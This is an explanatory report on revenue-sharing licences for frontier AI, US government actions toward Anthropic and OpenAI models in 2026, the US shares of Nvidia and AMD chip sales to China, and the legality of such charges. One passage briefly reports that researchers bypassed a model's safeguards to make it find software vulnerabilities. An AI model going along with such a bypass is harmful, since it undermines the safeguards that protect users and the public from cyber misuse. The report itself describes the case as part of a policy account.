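# Revenue-sharing licences for frontier AI: how they work and what they do to safety

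## What a revenue-sharing licence is

A revenue-sharing licence is a government permit to build, release or sell a product on condition that the holder pays the state a percentage of the resulting sales. In artificial intelligence (AI), the idea mainly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable current models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The closest real case is the US government's claim to 15 per cent, and later 25 per cent, of certain AI chip sales to China. Governments and companies have so far only discussed ways for the state to take a share of the proceeds from the models themselves.

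Under a revenue-sharing licence, the payment rises with sales, and the public body that grants permission (the licensing authority) can also refuse, suspend or withdraw it. The arrangement differs from an ordinary sales tax because the authority can refuse permission, and from a fee because the payment depends on sales.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) lists the company's then flagship model at $30 per million output tokens, a token being a word or part of a word. A hypothetical 15 per cent revenue share would take $4.50 of that. If those tokens cost OpenAI $27 to produce, the payment would turn a $3 profit into a $1.50 loss. A profit share at the same rate would take 45 cents, because it applies only to what is left after costs.

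The payment depends on the model's revenue, not on the cost of reviewing the model or the damage it might do. A developer whose model earns ten times as much pays ten times as much, even if the authority's review took no longer and the model is no more dangerous. Critics of such deals therefore worry about rent extraction, in which an authority obtains payment unrelated to any cost or harm by using its power to refuse or withdraw permission.

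### How it differs from other charges

| Arrangement | What triggers the payment | What the state measures | What happens if the firm does not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue-sharing licence | A sale under the permission | Sales, before costs | The authority can suspend or withdraw the permission, after which further sales are unlawful |
| User fee | A request for a service, such as the review of an application | The cost of the service | The authority does not provide the service |
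| General tax | A taxable event, such as a sale or a year's income, for every firm in the class | The base set in the tax statute | The firm owes a debt, with interest and penalties, but can normally go on selling |
| Fine | A breach of a rule | The gravity of the breach, sometimes with a ceiling tied to turnover | The state enforces the debt, through the courts if need be |
| Profit share | A profit, under a licence, a contract or a statute | Sales, after costs | The firm loses the permission or owes a debt, depending on the instrument |
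| Public shareholding | A dividend, or a sale of the stock | The state's fraction of the company | Usually nothing: a company that declares no dividend owes none, and the state keeps its stock |

The last column matters most. A firm can generally keep selling its product during a dispute with the tax office, but it may be unable to do so during a dispute with a licensing authority, which leaves it far less room to contest the amount it owes. The distinction is not always clear in practice, since a state can also refuse to renew a licence because the applicant has unpaid taxes.

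The state collects a fine when a company breaks a rule, but it collects a revenue share whenever the company makes a sale, whether or not the company has been careful. A token tax, which is a charge on the use of a language model, is a general tax if every seller owes it, and a revenue-sharing term only if payment is a condition of the licence. Public shareholdings, such as the 5 per cent stake OpenAI offered, do not require a licence.

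### What a licence for frontier AI could cover

A government could require permission before a company trains a model, before it releases one, or before it lets foreigners use one. The case for the first two predates any talk of sharing revenue. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed licences purely as a safety measure. Its 24 listed authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but being listed did not mean that an author or their employer endorsed every claim.

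Anderljung and colleagues based their argument on three features of the technology: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in wide use, and capabilities spread quickly through theft, leaks or imitation. A regulator can publicly name a firm, fine it or bar it from the market after it fails to comply, whereas a licence makes the developer show its compliance beforehand. Anderljung and colleagues pointed to air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, where governments already require permission first and regular reports afterwards.

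Under a release licence, which they called a deployment licence, a developer would have to meet safety standards before offering a new model widely, much as a drug company must test a medicine before selling it. They thought this might not be enough, because thieves can steal a model before its release, companies use models internally and test them with outside workers long before launch, and some models may never go on general sale. They therefore suggested a possible further licence for development, which would require a company to secure its models against theft, keep registers of safety incidents and assess the risks before a new training run. Precedents for licensing development are rarer, but US rules already require special certificates for experimental aircraft and registration for most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens.

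As evidence of support for licensing, Anderljung and colleagues cited statements at a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, a call for a licensing regime from Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND, and polls showing 52 and 70 per cent support. But they considered licensing justified only for the highest-risk activities, and possibly excessive for the models of 2023. They warned that rules could become fixed too early, that a regulator with too little expertise could fall under the influence of the companies it oversees, and that licensing could entrench the largest firms. The only payments they suggested in connection with licences were state subsidies to help smaller developers comply.

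A revenue share fits this scheme poorly. A training run has no sales, so a percentage of sales yields nothing at that stage, and a dangerous model that its developer keeps for internal use never yields anything. The payment is better suited to release and export, when the developer has customers. An authority that depended on it would therefore earn least from overseeing the internal work that, according to the 2023 paper, release licences might miss.

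### The permission without the payment: the United States in 2026

Congress has not enacted a licence for frontier models, and President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 does not create one. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that nothing "in this section" authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. Under that section, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyber operations. Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for these models. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with the government.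 Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* reports that some officials had earlier likened the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the US drug regulator.

The disclaimer applies only to section 3. Section 5(a) preserves every power that agencies already hold under other laws, including export control, which the Commerce Department used ten days later.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of its newest model. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone. The export rule therefore removed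 the models from the US market as well, three days after their launch.

The concern involved a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that the technique exposed none of the model's exceptional abilities. The company still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also interrupts harmless coding requests more often. The threat of lost sales led Anthropic to change its safeguards within three weeks, without a revenue share. It is harder to judge how much risk the change removed, because Anthropic was best placed to describe the original danger and also had the strongest reason to play it down.

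The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Its letter said that "a license is no longer required" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), so one had been required for the previous 18 days. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company failed to meet its commitments.

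None of those conditions is a payment. The closest is "a significant compute allocation to support government testing and research", which appears in Anthropic's own list of commitments. Compute is the processing power that models run on, so this is a contribution in kind. It is more like a user fee than a revenue share, because it supports review and research and has no stated link to sales. It is also not clear that Commerce demanded it. Anthropic described the list as a mixture of existing work and new proposals.

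In the same month, two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied on 26 June with a preview for vetted partners, who numbered about 20 according to Stan's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (2026). When it announced the preview, OpenAI objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

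Further testing followed at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer officials' questions, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approves OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout after safety testing*. A source told Axios that the administration had then given the "green light" (*Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI also claimed to have received a green light from government leadership, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

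### Is this a licensing system?

The Center for American Progress, a Washington policy institute critical of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government's steps together amount to a licence, though it concedes that no single step does. Its reasoning is that the executive decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, without explicit authority from Congress. On this view, OpenAI's consent in late June was voluntary in name only, because the government had just taken a competitor's product off the market.

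A reasonable reply is that the order is voluntary as written, OpenAI received a request, and the action against Anthropic rested on claimed national security powers and ended within three weeks. The Center for American Progress itself acknowledges that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. A developer refusing a request and releasing its model anyway would settle the matter, but neither company tried this.

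Whether something counts as a revenue-sharing licence, though, depends less on what the permission is called than on whether the state can refuse it. The Anthropic episode meets that test, because for 18 days the company needed a licence to give foreigners access to the two models. Without one, it kept Fable 5 offline for everyone throughout that period. It restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organisations, after the government, by Anthropic's account, approved that step on 26 June. The evidence from GPT-5.6 is weaker and depends on how seriously OpenAI took what happened to Anthropic. Both companies dislike how improvised the government's use of this power has been, and Anthropic wants a statute that would let the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process grounded in technical facts.

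According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, the administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but had still not published it by 13 October. A company cannot show that an official's request is improper if nobody outside government knows what officials may ask for. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two sources are not independent. That article describes a hypothetical president who holds back one company's model while approving a model from a competitor in which he has invested. It does not discuss payments to the state, but the same discretion under unpublished rules would make them easier to demand.

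Later commitments and proposals have not created a federal licence. On 29 September six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contains promises on internal controls and audits that Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes as voluntary. At a later meeting the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. HeadTopics' *White House Sets AI Safety Milestones for Tech Giants*, a news summary, calls these measures "mandated", which seems inconsistent with the accord's voluntary terms. Bills in Congress would require evaluations before release and mechanisms for shutting models down, but none had become law by late November, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the field.

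California may go further. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for state safety standards, compulsory independent testing during training and release, and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). A shutdown power would do much of what a licence does, but these are still only recommendations.

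As of early December 2026, no government is publicly known to have taken a share of a frontier developer's revenue as a condition of a licence, though an unpublished framework could contain such terms. On present evidence, the United States has something close to a licence but has not attached a revenue payment to it.

### Two claims about adding the payment

Supporters of a revenue share can claim that it aligns the state and the firm with the public, which receives part of the gains from a technology whose risks it already bears. They can add that the state has a reason to keep the industry alive and trusted, and therefore to insist on care, because a serious accident would cut off future payments.

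The opposing claim is that a revenue share pays the state to permit harm. The government loses revenue whenever it refuses or suspends a licence, while the people harmed by a bad approval may receive none of the money.

A hypothetical case shows how the two claims differ. A model will bring in $10 billion of sales, and there is a 1 per cent chance that it causes an accident costing outsiders $200 billion. The expected public harm is 1 per cent of $200 billion, or $2 billion. A 15 per cent share of sales gives the state $1.5 billion. A government that weighed all the expected harm against its receipts would be $500 million short, and would need other public benefits or better safeguards before approving the model. An official responsible only for this year's budget would see $1.5 billion in receipts and a 99 per cent chance of no accident.

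## The US share of AI chip sales to China, 2025–2026

The Trump administration has tried a version of the revenue-sharing licence for AI chips. In August 2025 it asked Nvidia and AMD, two American designers of AI processors, for 15 per cent of their revenue from certain sales to China. In January 2026 it set up a way to collect 25 per cent on a more powerful chip. Nvidia stopped shipping that November.

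### The 15 per cent deal

The deal concerned Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, which the companies had designed for China to stay within earlier US export limits. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 there, according to Nvidia (2025). Mobile World Live reported that the government cited the risk that the chips would be used in a Chinese supercomputer or diverted to one. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the restriction, without giving the government a share. AMD recorded a charge of about $800 million on the MI308, according to its *Form 10-K/A* (2026).

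The administration changed its policy in July. Gordon (2025), in *U.S.-China chip war*, quotes semiconductor researcher Ray Wang as saying that officials first signalled the new licences as part of a trade truce with Beijing and that the 15 per cent was an add-on, an "opportunity to raise government revenue". The companies agreed to the 15 per cent over the weekend of 9 and 10 August, and Trump confirmed the deal on 11 August. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent soon proposed extending the arrangement: "Now that we have the model and the beta test, why not expand it?"

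The government therefore decided to allow sales before it settled the revenue share. Sources disagree about when it issued the licences. Fortune (2025) reported that it began issuing them in July, but according to the call transcript published by AlphaStreet, it only started reviewing applications late that month, and Nvidia's filing, quoted by Capital Brief, dates the licences to August. If Nvidia's dates are right, officials may have held the licences back until they had the deal.

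The administration did not turn the deal into a rule. In August 2025 Nvidia reported that officials had "expressed an expectation" of 15 per cent but had published no regulation, and it warned that any such request could expose it to litigation. AMD's annual report used almost the same words six months later, although the company had been shipping MI308s under licence since the fourth quarter. There is no public confirmation that either company paid.

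Nvidia would have owed the government only about $7.5 million by 26 October, which is 15 per cent of the roughly $50 million in H20 revenue it had earned under the licences, according to Game Industry Library (2025). In August the company had thought it might sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter, which would have meant $300 million to $750 million for the government. Chinese officials had warned companies in government-related fields against Nvidia's chips, and regulators had summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 was a security risk.

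AMD did better, selling about $390 million of MI308 chips to China in the fourth quarter (StorageNewsletter's *AMD*). But its chief executive, Lisa Su, said these orders were from earlier in 2025 and had been waiting for a licence, and she forecast only $100 million for the next quarter (Sun 2026).

### From 15 to 25 per cent

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The US had not previously allowed this chip into China, and it has roughly twice the performance of the H20, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he checks out Nvidia memes*. The announcement followed a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Trump said the licences would depend on the United States receiving 25 per cent of the sales, a larger share than it took for the less powerful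 H20.

This time the administration did write rules. It used an export rule for the licence and an import duty for the money, both from 15 January 2026. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) and Financial Express (2026) describe the parts, which fit together as follows:

1. The exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that grants export licences. BIS previously presumed that it would refuse. It now considers the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case, and can still say no.
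2. The exporter must show that American customers have enough of the chip, and that making more for China will not use up factory capacity they need. Shipments to China and Macau cannot exceed 50 per cent of the quantity shipped to US customers for domestic use. If those customers receive 200,000 chips, up to 100,000 can go to China.
3. The Chinese buyer must have adequate security procedures, including screening.
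4. The chips, which the manufacturer TSMC makes in Taiwan, travel to the United States, where an independent laboratory checks their performance.
5. On entering the country, they incur a duty of 25 per cent of their value.
6. The exporter ships them on to China, and gets none of the duty back.

Trump imposed the duty through *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), a proclamation under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. Section 232 lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The duty applies only to chips within two narrow bands of processing power and memory speed. White & Case infers that Trump's officials chose the bands to cover the H200 and the MI325X.

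Even those chips are exempt if the importer wants them for US data centres, repairs, research and development, start-ups, consumer products, civil industry or the public sector, and the Commerce Secretary can add further exemptions. The tax therefore falls mainly on chips passing through the US on their way to China, though the body of the proclamation does not mention China. Trump's stated reasons were to encourage domestic chipmaking and reduce reliance on imports. Those are odd reasons to tax a chip that enters the country for a test and then leaves.

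Legally, the 25 per cent is an import tax, not a term of the licence. (Whether the government may charge for an export licence at all is a separate legal question.) In practice, nobody can meet the testing condition without incurring the duty, so it works much like a revenue share. Unlike a revenue share, however, the duty falls due when the chip enters the United States, even if the Chinese buyer never takes delivery.

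### Which conditions serve security

The buyer checks affect who gets the chips, and the laboratory test confirms that a chip is no more powerful than the licence allows. The volume cap limits how much computing power China can buy and, together with the supply conditions, also protects American customers from shortages. The 25 per cent duty that Nvidia pays does none of these things, and it does not change how fast a chip runs.

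The duty also does not seem to have helped indirectly by raising chip prices so that Chinese companies bought fewer. Nvidia (2026) reported in its filing for the quarter to 26 July that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to customers and did not expect to, so Nvidia and ultimately its shareholders bore the cost.

Nvidia's gross margin that quarter was 75 per cent, so $100 of sales typically cost it $25 to supply. A duty of at most $25 would still leave it $50. The margin on the H200 may be different, but if it was close to 75 per cent, the duty gave Nvidia little reason to stop selling.

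Security and revenue are hard to separate as reasons for requiring the chips to be tested in the United States. American officials can supervise a laboratory at home more easily, which is a security reason for the requirement. But an independent laboratory in Taiwan could presumably measure the same specifications, and the chips would then avoid the import duty. Trump had announced the 25 per cent a month before the testing rule appeared, and it is hard to believe that revenue played no part in the choice.

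### China's own approvals

In the first half of 2026, the new licences led to almost no sales. As of May, the Commerce Department had cleared about 10 Chinese firms to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Nvidia had delivered nothing, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce in charge of export controls, told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports". He also called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

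The Chinese government was the main obstacle to sales. According to Nvidia's July-quarter filing, the US licensed "small amounts" of H200s, but the Chinese government restricted those sales, and Nvidia shipped only a fraction of what the licences allowed. The company took a $0.4 billion charge for H200 stock and purchase commitments as demand fell.

China was in effect running its own licensing system. In August it approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent under case-by-case import licences, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). James understands that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

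Beijing wanted its technology companies to use domestic processors, though many would have preferred Nvidia's. Each sale therefore needed approval from both Washington and Beijing. Only Washington took a share of the revenue in return for its approval, but for most of the year Beijing's approval had more effect on how many chips were sold.

Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products (the chip generation that includes the H200 and H20) to China in the quarter to 25 October. Reuters reported that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and that around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland (Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*).

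If that quarter's $2.4 billion in sales had covered all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, the price would have been $4,000 each, far too little for a processor of this kind. Most of those chips therefore cannot have been part of the quarter's sales. It is unclear who owned them or whether they had passed through the United States and incurred the duty.

### The halt and the new export rule

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that "we are no longer shipping licensed Hopper data center products to China". She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

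Others have suggested reasons for Nvidia's decision. According to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, Huang had resigned the week before, after reports of a relationship with a woman whom US authorities have linked to Chinese intelligence. Beijing has denied trying to spy on him. CBS News also quotes Dilin Wu, a strategist at the broker Pepperstone, who thought Nvidia was trying to "reassure regulators that compliance comes first". The company had just formed a board committee to oversee its national security policies and export compliance. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* points to pressure from lawmakers in both parties.

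Another possible explanation is commercial, as Beijing was not letting enough chips in. The duty would have made this worse, because an exporter cannot recover the 25 per cent it has paid on a chip if the buyer is unable to take delivery. But Nvidia has not said that this influenced its decision.

The Indian Express still describes the US licences as available. If so, Nvidia, not the government, ended the arrangement. A licensing authority can set the percentage of revenue it takes but cannot require a licence holder to make sales.

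The day before Kress spoke, BIS released a new rule on remote access, which means renting computing power from chips in someone else's data centre. The rule requires a licence when a supplier knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company headquartered in China, or in certain other restricted countries, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the export rules' measure of computing power. An H200-class chip has between 14,000 and 17,500 units, so the threshold is roughly 700 to 850 such chips.

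According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts recipients with US headquarters if they report monthly. Katten's key points include customer checks and reporting duties but do not mention a share of sales.

The rule mainly targets Chinese use of chips outside China, so it does not by itself explain why Nvidia stopped its direct sales to China. Nvidia may lose far more revenue from the rule than those direct sales were worth. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the company would lose $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to World Journal's Chinese-language article *Nvidia終止對中銷售H200 川普政府25%晶片抽成沒了*. Kress replied that demand elsewhere was strong enough to leave total revenue unaffected.

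Unusually, BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) treats this as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue it.

### What the government may have collected

The 25 per cent share of Nvidia's $2.4 billion is $600 million. The table shows the same calculation for the other periods with public sales figures.

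| Period | Chips | Reported sales to China | Rate | Implied payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August to 26 October 2025 | Nvidia H20 | About $50 million | 15 per cent, expected by officials | $7.5 million |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | AMD MI308 | About $390 million | 15 per cent, expected by officials | $58.5 million |
| Quarter to 26 July 2026 | Nvidia H200 | Under 1 per cent of $89.0 billion in data-centre revenue | 25 per cent duty | Under $223 million |
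| Quarter to 25 October 2026 | Nvidia licensed Hopper | $2.4 billion | 25 per cent duty | $600 million |

The $600 million is only a rough estimate. The duty is charged on a chip's value at import, which may be lower than the price the Chinese customer pays. The $2.4 billion may also include sales of H20s, which the duty does not appear to cover, and Nvidia has not disclosed how much of it came from the H200. A chip can also enter the United States in one quarter and be counted as a sale in the next. The government may never publish separate receipts for such a narrow duty, and without them nobody outside government can check the estimate.

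The total would be less than $0.9 billion even if the companies paid everything in the table. The table omits some smaller amounts, such as 15 per cent of the $100 million that AMD forecast for early 2026. The total is very small for a federal government that collects trillions of dollars a year, though officials in August 2025 could reasonably have expected more.

### The security argument

The administration argued mainly that the sales would keep China dependent on American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack", and Bessent warned against letting Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, set the standard for other countries. If Chinese programmers write their software for Nvidia's chips, Huawei has fewer customers and less money to catch up. In January, Kessler similarly argued that H200 sales "under controlled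 conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

Officials also argued that relaxing US export controls was necessary to restart rare earth supplies from China. China processes around 90 per cent of the world's rare earths and had cut off exports, which threatened American carmakers and defence firms.

Opponents replied that the chips help China train advanced AI models and could help its armed forces. The government had given the same reason for restricting the H20, and it applies more strongly to a chip with twice the performance. Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Gordon that decisions now followed "political whim" instead of careful calculation of Chinese military power. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Trump of turning export controls into a "bargaining chip" in talks with China.

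Beijing's response has weakened the dependence argument, which holds only if China accepts the chips in large numbers. Beijing rationed them because it did not want to become dependent. The opposing argument has some support from Tencent's president, Martin Lau, who said that the November rule "sets everyone back in China", which suggests that access to American chips matters to Chinese developers.

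However, World Journal also reports signs that the leading Chinese models were trained, probably in data centres abroad, on Blackwell chips, a more advanced generation that the US does not allow into China. If so, a few tens of thousands of H200s would have added little. At the volumes that seem to have reached the mainland, both the benefit and the harm were probably small. Both would have been larger if the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong had been delivered.

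The payment does not help either side of this argument. If the sales make the United States safer, it should want them even without a share of the revenue, and if they don't, $600 million in general revenue does not make the chips any less useful to the Chinese military. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, complained that the deal signalled to the world that "American national security principles are negotiable for the right fee". John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, objected that it gave the government an incentive to license sales that would improve China's AI.

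### Did the money drive the approvals?

There is evidence that the money mattered. Trump twice presented the payment as the price of a licence. In 2025 the government restricted a chip that Nvidia had been selling freely, and four months later it asked for a share of the revenue in return for letting sales resume. This is consistent with rent extraction, but also with officials restricting the chip for security reasons, trading the restriction away in negotiations with Beijing and then noticing they could charge for licences.

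The order of events favours the second account, at least for the H20, since officials had signalled that they would grant the licences before anyone agreed on the 15 per cent share. In the same period, the Commerce Department held off adding the AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to its list of restricted companies, because the administration wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Nobody is reported to have paid for that leniency, which suggests that diplomacy alone could have produced the chip licences too.

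The administration also refused Nvidia's request to sell Blackwell chips to China, although a quarter of that revenue could have been worth much more than a quarter of the revenue from H200s. It capped the volume of H200 sales too, which limited its own receipts. Both decisions are difficult to explain if revenue was the main aim. The November rule is weaker evidence, despite its potential cost to Nvidia, because the government had no share of those overseas sales to lose.

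The payment may still have played a smaller role. It may have made a decision that Trump already favoured easier to defend at home, or been the deciding factor for the H200, whose announcement included the 25 per cent share from the start. There is no comparable case in which the same administration considered the same chip without a payment.

It is also unclear whether the revenue would have made officials reluctant to withdraw a licence, because Nvidia stopped shipping before they had to decide. Kessler has given Congress a list of H200 applications and their status, which might at least show how often the department refused them, but the list is confidential.

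## When a government may lawfully charge for permission

A US agency can charge a company a fee for a service, such as reviewing its application, but it needs authority from Congress to impose a tax. A revenue share resembles a fee because the company pays for a licence it requested. It also resembles a tax because the amount depends on the company's sales and the government can spend the money on anything.

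### Fees and taxes

The leading case is about cable television. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) estimated that it spent $1,145,400 a year regulating cable systems, and tried to recover roughly that amount by charging them 30 cents per subscriber per year. Customers typically paid about $5 a month, so the charge came to half a per cent of revenue. The FCC relied on a 1952 law that lets agencies set fair fees, taking into account the cost to the government, the "value to the recipient" and the public interest.

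In *National Cable Television Assn., Inc. v. United States* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court told the FCC to reconsider its charge on cable companies. Justice William O. Douglas explained that a fee follows from a voluntary act, such as applying to practise law or run a broadcast station, and pays for a benefit that other people do not share. The FCC's supervision also protected the public, and he said the cable companies should not have to pay for that protection. An agency that set charges by its own view of the public interest would be "in search of revenue in the manner of an Appropriations Committee". Douglas also thought that a charge set high to discourage an activity was a kind of tax, and therefore a matter for Congress.

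The FCC had only tried to cover its costs. A charge of 15 per cent of sales has no link to costs, so it is much harder to defend as a fee. The government could reply that Douglas accepted "value to the recipient" as the proper measure. If a licence brings Nvidia $2 billion of sales, $300 million might seem a fair reflection of its value. But in *Seafarers International Union v. Coast Guard* (1996), the federal appeals court in Washington measured a licence fee by what the service cost the agency, not by what the licence was worth to its holder.

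A fee set as a percentage of revenue can still be lawful if a legislature has authorised it. Cities routinely charge cable operators for the right to operate, and Congress caps the fee at 5 per cent of gross revenue, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit explained in *City of Dallas v. Federal Communications Commission* (1997). The cities are also selling the use of their own streets, where the operators run cables, whereas the Commerce Department does not own the chips that Nvidia wants to export.

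### The ban on export licence fees

Congress has gone further for exports by barring the government from charging a fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application (50 U.S.C. § 4815(c), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018). However, the U.S. Code (2012) requires weapons brokers to pay a registration fee.

Vivian Dong, a lawyer at the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, argues in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (2026) that both chip shares break this rule. She wants companies and states to sue. For the 15 per cent share, she can quote Trump's account of telling Nvidia's chief executive, "I want you to pay us as a country something" in return for the licences.

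The government's best argument is that the ban covers charges for licence applications, not for sales under a licence, since a company with a licence but no sales would owe nothing. But on this reading BIS, the export licensing bureau, could charge any price for approving an application as long as it reviewed the application for free, which would make the ban almost pointless. *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions*, in Export Compliance Daily, also reports a BIS official's statement that the licences did not spell out the deal, which helps the government's case. Thea Kendler, who ran export licensing under President Biden, thought the legal authority "murky" even if the payments were side deals.

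The ban is less clearly a problem for the 25 per cent share, because Trump imposed that share as an import duty under another law. *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), by legal staff at the Congressional Research Service, says it is arguable that the ban's phrase "in connection with" also rules out using a second statute to charge for an export licence. The report found no court decision interpreting the ban.

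The lack of precedent creates a procedural problem for a challenger. The export law blocks the usual route to challenge an agency's decision in court. Dong expects judges to step in anyway if BIS plainly violates a specific and clear prohibition, and she notes that two earlier challenges to BIS failed because the plaintiffs could not identify such a prohibition. The 15 per cent share might meet that test, but the 25 per cent duty is harder to call a plain violation because neutral lawyers find the point debatable.

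### An import duty on goods bound for export

Section 232, the basis of the 25 per cent duty, allows a president to "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that this power can include licence fees on imports. The objection is that the duty does not seem aimed at imports, because it exempts most or all domestic uses and falls mainly on chips that enter the country for the test that BIS requires.

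The Congressional Research Service suggests that a court might therefore see the government as arranging imports in order to tax them. The timing also looks bad, because Trump announced the original revenue share four months before the Commerce Secretary completed the investigation that section 232 requires. The government had not published the Secretary's report by March 2026.

Defenders of the duty can argue that a manufacturer could avoid it by making the chips in the United States, which the president says he wants. They can add that courts have traditionally given presidents some latitude on tariffs, although the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* may have reduced it. The manufacturing argument is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if the duty also applied to foreign chips that stay in the country.

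### The emergency-tariff ruling

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Trump's emergency tariffs in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (Paul, Weiss, *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*). He had imposed them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows a president to "regulate" imports and exports in an emergency. The majority reasoned that a tariff is a tax and that a power to regulate something does not include a power to tax it (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*).

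This makes the 15 per cent share harder to defend. The emergency law was a possible fallback, and it uses the same word, "regulate", for both exports and imports. The reasoning also suggests that the government's power to control exports would not let it charge for them even without section 4815(c).

The ruling changes much less for the 25 per cent duty, which does not rest on emergency powers. The majority contrasted the emergency law with section 232, which it said does authorise duties. That helps the government but does not settle whether section 232 covers a duty on goods that are only passing through.

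### The constitutional ban on export taxes

Congress could repeal section 4815(c) or widen section 232, but it could not authorise a tax on exports, because the Constitution's Export Clause forbids any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State".

The Supreme Court has applied the clause to charges on the process of exporting as well as on the goods. In *Thames & Mersey Marine Insurance Co. v. United States* (1915), it struck down a stamp tax on marine insurance for export shipments because insuring the voyage was an integral part of exporting. The clause does allow user fees. To distinguish a user fee from a tax, the Fifth Circuit asked in *Trafigura Trading LLC v. United States* (2022) whether the charge depended on the quantity or value of the exports, and how closely it matched the services the government provided. Under that test, a duty of 25 per cent of a chip's value clearly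 looks like a tax, and the administration does not appear to have claimed that it is a user fee.

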